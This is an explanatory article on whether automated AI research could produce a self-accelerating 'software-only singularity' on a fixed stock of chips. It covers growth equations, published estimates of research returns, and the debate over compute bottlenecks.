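# Software-only singularity: can automated AI research accelerate progress without automating chip design and production?

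## What is a software-only singularity?

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems do the work of improving AI software, and each improvement brings the next one sooner, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Many writers call it a software intelligence explosion. The idea attracts interest largely because a new chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it. If better software were enough to sustain the process, AI progress might speed up within months, inside one company. The pace would also depend on factories and power supply if every step needed more chips.

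### Compute, software and what a developer does with its chips

AI systems improve because developers use more compute, meaning more or better chips and the calculations those chips perform, and because they write better software. Software here means everything that makes AI better on the same chips. Examples in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) include training algorithms, synthetic data (training material that models generate), improvements made after the main training run, and ways of using computation at run time, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds better management of research and new paradigms in AI.

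Researchers combine hardware and software progress in one measure called effective compute, which is a developer's physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software relative to some earlier date. Suppose a new training method matches last year's best model with a third of the calculations. A developer using it on last year's chips has three times last year's effective compute, and a developer that has also quadrupled its chips has twelve times as much. As a rule of thumb, Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The measure works less well for a method that does something older software could not have done on any number of chips, because the gain can't be cleanly converted into an equivalent amount of hardware.

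A developer divides its compute among four uses: training the models it will release, running experiments to test research ideas, running AI systems that do research for it, and serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of the total. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

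Serving customers takes a large share of AI companies' compute, though not always the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for serving its products. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and about $2.7 billion on compute for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to its IPO prospectus (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

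The share of compute that automated researchers use is the hardest of the four to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track three things, one of which is how compute is allocated. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is the closest public figure, but it may well include compute for experiments that AI systems launch, as well as compute for running the systems themselves.

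The division matters because the four uses compete when the stock of chips is fixed. A chip running an automated researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time. Given its 2025 split, OpenAI could have doubled the compute available for research by no longer serving customers, but it could do so only once.

### How the loop works

The loop begins when a developer gives an AI system research work such as writing code, designing experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. This adds to the developer's research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that go into research, whether from people or machines. With more and better labour, the developer finds software improvements faster. Those improvements lead to a successor that does better research, or that needs fewer calculations for the same work, so the same chips can run more copies of it or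 run each copy faster. The successor then takes over the research, and the loop repeats.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They add that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

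However, having a hundred times as many workers does not make progress a hundred times as fast. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others. A common adjustment treats doubling the workforce as equivalent to having the same staff work about 1.6 times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The feedback loop can therefore weaken over time, depending on whether doubling research effort produces more or less than one doubling of software efficiency.

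The usual definition of a software-only singularity comes from Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, two AI safety researchers. They define it, roughly, as "increasing-returns growth (hyper-exponential)" that arises solely because AI systems increase the labour going into software research, with the compute input fixed. In hyper-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, rather than the same time as in exponential growth. In a reply to a reader, one of the two added that the process should raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, which is about five years of software progress at the then-current rate.

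In practice, nobody expects compute to stay fixed. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic's prospectus describes a dependence on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The assumption of fixed compute is used to isolate the effect of software progress. A software-only singularity could happen while a company was buying chips as fast as it could, provided that software progress would have kept accelerating without them. Similarly, faster progress at a company whose compute is quadrupling every year does not by itself show that the software loop is responsible.

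### Speed-up, acceleration and singularity

Discussions of a software-only singularity often conflate three outcomes, which a simple example can distinguish. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the improved successor that replaces it in research. Suppose it starts at twelve months and software efficiency doubles with each generation.

In the first outcome, automation cuts the generation time to four months and it stays there. This is a one-time speed-up that makes progress three times as fast as before. It may not last. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up whenever developers first automate a feedback loop, but they expect progress to slow again if the loop is too weak.

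In a lasting acceleration, by contrast, successive rounds might take twelve months, then six, then four, then three, so that the tenth round is ten times as fast as the first. The pace rises without limit, but so does the total time taken by all the rounds. Efficiency therefore passes every finite level eventually without becoming infinite on any date.

In another case, each round takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into twenty-four months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The first two rounds are the same as in the previous case, so an observer at eighteen months could not distinguish the two cases.

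The equations can obscure the distinction between the last two cases. Many recent models treat improvement as continuous, and in their most common form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows how much this result depends on the form of the equations. If improvement instead happens in separate rounds, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. The size of the gain in each round hardly matters. Suppose each round lasts three months, and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year the software is 1,024 times as efficient, and its doubling time has fallen from three months to about three weeks. Progress has accelerated sharply, but it can never become a singularity if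 the generation time stays fixed.

In practice, generation times seem to have a floor. Davidson and colleagues put the time to train a new leading model at about three months, although developers can improve an existing model in much less. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero, and doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor most closely associated with the "technological singularity", found a literal one implausible.

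The definition of a "software-only singularity" is weaker than the name suggests. Greenblatt and Mallen require only faster-than-exponential growth, which the second outcome already involves. "Intelligence explosion" is looser still. Davidson and colleagues apply the term to any case in which AI makes AI progress very fast, even if the pace then stops rising, while Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A large enough one-time speed-up could therefore count as a software intelligence explosion without being a software-only singularity, and some disagreements about likelihood are partly about which event is meant.

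### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument was about machines in general and did not distinguish software from hardware.

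The early mathematical models of a singularity relied on improvements in hardware. Ord describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It starts from Moore's Law, in this case the regular doubling of computing speed, and assumes that AI systems do the research needed for each doubling. When speed doubles, these systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and the series reaches a singularity after four years.

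The roboticist Hans Moravec refined the model in 1999 and 2003 by asking how much faster each generation of machines would have to be to produce a singularity. He found that a speed-up in proportion to the number of generations, as in the sequence of twelve, six, four and three months above, is not enough, but a speed-up in proportion to the square of that number is. Both models leave out that Moore's Law has needed ever more researchers and capital to keep going, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly it is designed.

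Later work moved the loop into software. The recent models that Ord surveys borrow from growth economics, and the quantity that grows in them is often AI efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply. This avoids having to measure intelligence. But Ord points out that these models therefore describe a "labour explosion", in which the workers multiply but need not get any cleverer, so the models may understate what a real process would do. Chan and colleagues give two practical reasons for considering software first. AI systems are improving quickly at this kind of work, and a developer can use an improved system for further research almost at once.

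It is unclear who coined the term "software-only singularity". Greenblatt and Mallen, writing after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in 2024, presented it as a category people already used. Discussion of their essay draws on Tom Davidson's earlier presentations about explosive growth and the speed of AI progress.

### Three loops and a dispute about chips

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up AI progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip design loop, which they call the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, and eventually build the factories, mines and transport needed to produce them. Each loop has a longer delay than the one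 before. Training a new model takes around three months, bringing a new chip design into production and making a large stock of it takes many months, and building a factory takes years. They expect the loops to be automated in the same order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones start.

The main objection to a software-only singularity is the compute bottleneck. Researchers propose ideas and write the code to test them, but they need chips to run the tests. If automation makes labour abundant while the supply of chips stays fixed, researchers end up waiting for chips, and adding more researchers achieves little. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers can't tell good ideas from bad without chips, and that chips have no useful work to run without researchers. Chan and colleagues list the compute bottleneck as one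 of four frictions, along with diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and processes that simply take time, and they judge the evidence on the bottleneck mixed.

One reply is that software research can get around the shortage of computing power. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large models. A larger and more capable workforce might be able to do this for more results, choose its experiments more carefully, and write more efficient code so that each chip can run more of them.

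The other reply accepts that chips may limit progress but proposes that AI could raise that limit through the two hardware loops. Davidson and colleagues stress that an intelligence explosion could still follow if the software loop alone proved too weak, though it would no longer be software-only. Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Building new factories would slow the process, everyone would see what AI could do, and ASML and the Dutch government might gain a say in what happened next.

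## Can software improvement sustain itself on fixed chips?

Even if experiments needed no chips, the software loop could slow to a halt, because improvements tend to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once. If labour is the only input that matters, a simple growth equation can weigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements against the extra research labour that better software provides.

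### The growth equation

Most work on the question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the progress. Duplicated effort lowers λ. One rule of thumb is that doubling the workforce produces only about 1.6 times as much progress, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7.

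The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a research staff of constant size could keep doubling software efficiency at regular intervals. If β is 1, each doubling takes the same staff twice as long as the one before.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it depends on the software. Suppose that a stock of chips C runs the automated researchers, and that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research work those chips can do. Then L = C · A in suitable units, and the equation becomes:

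dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software efficiency:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only the last term can change. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent, so the values in Ord's paper are not comparable with those below.)

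The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. The same chips then supply four times as much labour, which is more than enough to bring the next doubling of effort sooner. If r is one half, doubling the effort yields only about 40% more labour, and the next doubling takes longer.

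Steady growth in the number of chips does not change the condition. If C grows by a constant percentage each year and r is below 1, software progress approaches a constant rate instead of accelerating indefinitely. That rate can still be high. With r at 0.8, software efficiency would eventually double four times for each doubling of C. Progress might also speed up temporarily before settling near that rate.

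### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did the work. If software efficiency and research labour both grew at steady rates over some period, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while labour doubled, r would be log 3 divided by log 2, or about 1.6.

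In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might create dramatically more advanced systems within months on the same chips. They expected limited compute and long training runs to slow this down, but thought developers could plausibly work around both.

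Later work relies most on the estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Tadepalli lists some of these alongside Davidson and Houlden's estimate for computer vision and Erdil and colleagues' estimate for chess programs.

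| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The central estimates lean towards acceleration, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The widest of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges is for reinforcement learning, from 0.38 to 2.71. For language models, the most relevant field, even the low end of the range is slightly above 1.

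It would be a mistake to read too much into that, and Ho and Whitfill themselves think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. One problem is that they measured labour by the number of different authors who had published in a field, but ideas also come from neighbouring fields and from company researchers who don't publish. If the uncounted workforce grew faster than the counted one, the true r is lower than the estimate.

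Another problem is what to count as better software. The existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how little compute it takes to run a model. Chan and colleagues show that L = C · A can still hold if better training produces more capable researchers instead of more of them, but only if capability gains translate proportionally into an equivalent number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The assumption could also understate the value of capability gains, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

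### How quickly the pace could rise

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's results would imply if r stayed the same and nothing else limited progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would therefore multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.

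They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second would take about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months in total, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

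The timing depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. If λ were 0.7 and r the same, β would be about 0.5. The tenfold rise in pace would then need about 17 doublings and take two years and eight months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump when millions of automated researchers begin work.

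The equation cannot hold indefinitely. If the doublings in the original example kept getting shorter, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits. Training each new generation of models also takes time.

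### Why capability and efficiency both matter

In the growth equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. People do the remaining tasks. The number of people and the stock of chips are fixed. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

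If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, it does more of the work it can already do, and the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can stand in for another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine tenths. These gains are large but happen only once, and further progress requires AI to take over more of the tasks.

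Suppose AI capability improves but efficiency does not. AI can do more kinds of work, but the same compute must be divided among them. Total research output can't exceed what human researchers and the existing AI labour can produce together, so growth slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore needs two returns to be above 1. The efficiency return, which is r applied to the cost of running AI, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same effort. The lower return determines whether progress keeps accelerating. In this model, AI research doesn't have to become fully automated if the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

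To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combined four measures of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. The most direct one tracks the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That compute has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Together, the four measures give an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

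The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Less than half of the growth in task length came from better software, and the rest came from more compute. Even so, Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

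Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The outcome also depends most on how fast efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

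This model uses all of its chips to run automated researchers and none to test their ideas. The 49% therefore concerns only whether AI labour could take over from human labour quickly enough, and a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an explosion in any of those simulations. The data also have gaps. For instance, the GPQA measure covers only April 2024 to November 2025, while the staffing figures go back to late 2022. The model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain, while some forecasts expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

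### A test for partly automated research

It is also possible to ask whether today's mixture of people and AI already has a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for this by following an improvement once around the loop. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises with research effort, which plays the role of r
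- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

They set the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. There is almost no direct evidence about the second quantity. The condition holds if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

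As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the 15% threshold would have taken a gain of around ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably even further from the threshold.

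An average over the whole period could hide a loop that was stronger at the end. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But their value of 1 for the return to research may be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1.

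The condition could also hold at one moment and later fail. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, since AI is likely to help most with work whose results are easy to check. AI could also get much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other economically useful work.

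### The case for strong diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the other values Cunningham and colleagues chose, a shortfall that large would mean each point on the capabilities index adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. The total gain over the same 16 points would be between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, not fourfold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI has sped up research so far.

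Naam expects AI progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology, but not a runaway process. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the main reasons. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who do find an acceleration. However, they find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

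The growing effort needed for each improvement doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Every estimate of r above already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and even with r at 1.9, research effort has to keep growing to maintain steady progress. An explosion depends on whether the effort needed for the next improvement rises faster than the supply of research labour that the last one makes possible. Naam's estimate of the strength of the loop addresses this directly, so it is a better argument against an explosion than the growing effort is.

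The main weakness of Naam's argument is that it relies on measurements of a loop in which people still do much of the work. The condition that r be above 1 applies after full automation, when a gain in software efficiency directly increases research labour. If AI can do only short pieces of research, we would expect a weak loop today whether or not r would be above 1 after full automation. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence that an explosion has not started than that it can't happen. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and may be doing so again.

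The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel says that in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and can find many overlooked results by persisting and by connecting ideas from different areas. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

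The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect a large speed-up once AI matches the best human researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration would last. Picking up results that people overlooked uses up the easy gains faster, and β determines what happens after that.

Evidence from Anthropic more directly challenges Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration. According to Smith, METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November 2026 and guessed that AI caused around 80% of a recent acceleration there. Smith cautions that the data are not public and that METR relied on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Even if METR is right, r could still be below 1, because Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing fast.

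### What growing compute does to the estimates

A more basic problem with all of these estimates is that they rely on past software progress, which happened while compute was growing several-fold a year. A software-only singularity would have to happen without that growth. Chan and colleagues expect this difference to bias the estimates of r upwards.

Part of the problem is that researchers had more chips each year, so they could run more and larger experiments. An estimate that compares software progress only with the number of researchers attributes the progress made possible by extra chips to the researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, research labour grows 1.6-fold after allowing for duplicated effort, and the stock of chips grows fourfold. If all the progress is attributed to labour, r is about 2.7. If labour instead accounts for 60% of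 research input and chips for 40%, total research input grows about 2.3-fold a year, and software efficiency doubles 1.5 times each time that input doubles. With chips fixed, only the labour portion can grow, so r falls to 0.9 (60% of 1.5). The same historical record can therefore imply either a rapid explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much of the progress is attributed to chips.

The other part is that some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more when there is a lot of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Compared with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, these rates would give values of r of about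 1.1 and 0.5. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep training models as large as its current ones, but it would stop getting the gains that come from moving to ever larger ones.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme case, in which algorithms help only up to the level that training compute can support. If compute is 100 units, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. Researchers usually infer software progress by dividing capability by compute. In this case, they would have recorded steady software progress while compute grew, and none after it stopped growing.

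Real algorithms probably don't depend on scale that much, but the historical data can't show how much they do, so Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. In the most informative design that Cunningham and colleagues propose, an AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure how much progress each makes. To save money, the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people. It could also ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

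## Why might a fixed stock of chips stop the acceleration?

Estimates of r describe what research labour can achieve when nothing else is scarce. The compute bottleneck argument is that a shortage of chips for experiments would end a software-only acceleration even if r were well above 1.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Software improves when researchers find ideas that work, and they usually can't tell which ideas work without testing them.
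2. Tests use compute.
3. Labour and compute are complements in research.
4. The stock of chips is fixed.

If all four are true, there is a ceiling on the pace of software progress that no amount of research labour can lift.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 tests a month, and ten of those tests yield an idea that works. With more and better researchers, the company could catch bugs and discard weak ideas before testing. At best, every test would yield a working idea, and the software would improve ten times as fast. To go faster, the company would need smaller tests or ideas that each improve the software more. Meanwhile, good ideas keep getting harder to find, so each improvement takes more tests than the last and the pace falls from its peak.

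A software-only singularity has a fixed stock of chips by definition, and few people doubt that most tests use compute. People mainly disagree about how far labour can replace compute, and whether there are enough good ideas that don't need tests that use a lot of it.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for a compute bottleneck in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They would consider a software-only singularity about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think that assumption is most likely wrong. AI has had faster growth in experiment compute and faster progress than other kinds of software, each around three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit it doesn't show how well labour could replace them. If labour and experiments are complements, "any software-driven acceleration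 could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". An AI company would then need more chips, and AI could help it get them faster only if AI were used throughout the semiconductor supply chain.

Their other evidence comes from past automation. Software libraries, and later AI coding tools, took over much of the programming that research requires, and laboratories have long bought labour-saving equipment. None of this caused an explosion of scientific progress. Erdil and Barnett infer that research tasks are fairly strong complements to one another, though they acknowledge that this is little direct evidence about whether labour and experiments are complements. They also call all of this evidence low quality. They conclude that a software-only singularity should be considered unlikely by default.

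Epoch AI's earlier article *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that hardware and software have improved together because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient.

### A formula for the ceiling

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Applied to AI research, it is:

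pace = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today, so today's pace is also 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute today. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other.

The more familiar measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which describes how companies respond to prices. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 5% more compute per researcher. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative) and substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive).

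If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour L grows without limit, so the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) · K. With equal weights and today's compute, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace, which is 32 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero, the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α · L^(1−α). It has no ceiling, but with equal weights the pace grows only with the square root of labour.

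The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

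Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which roughly matches the second row. They say that an elasticity this low would make a software-only singularity fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

The ceiling depends heavily on the equal weights, which are a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research output in proportion to that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for a ρ of −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for a ρ of −0.4. Even with ρ at zero, a thousand times the labour would make progress only ten times as fast with that weight.

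### When growth could still be explosive

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into the growth equation for software. In the notation used earlier, the proportional growth rate of software efficiency becomes:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · F^λ · A^(−β)

F is the CES combination of experiment compute and labour. After full automation, labour rises in proportion to software efficiency A, while experiment compute stays fixed.

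Let s be the percentage by which F rises when labour rises by 1%. A 1% gain in software efficiency then raises the growth rate by λ · s per cent through the extra labour, and lowers it by β per cent because ideas have become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ · s is larger than β, or equivalently, when β is positive, if r · s is above 1. The conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for explosive growth depend on what happens to s as labour becomes abundant:

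- If σ is above 1, s approaches 1. Labour can replace compute almost completely, and the condition is the familiar one that r be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, s stays at labour's weight, 1 − α. With equal weights r must be above 2, and if compute has a weight of two thirds, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, s falls towards zero. Extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so growth can be explosive only if β is negative.

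A negative β would mean each improvement makes the next one easier to find, even after allowing for the ideas already used up. Then a fixed human staff on a fixed stock of chips could produce an intelligence explosion without any automation. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible". It also fits poorly with the record, since AI companies have had to multiply their staff and chips every year to keep software progress roughly steady.

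If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion still isn't guaranteed. The condition for one is demanding, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are all below 2.

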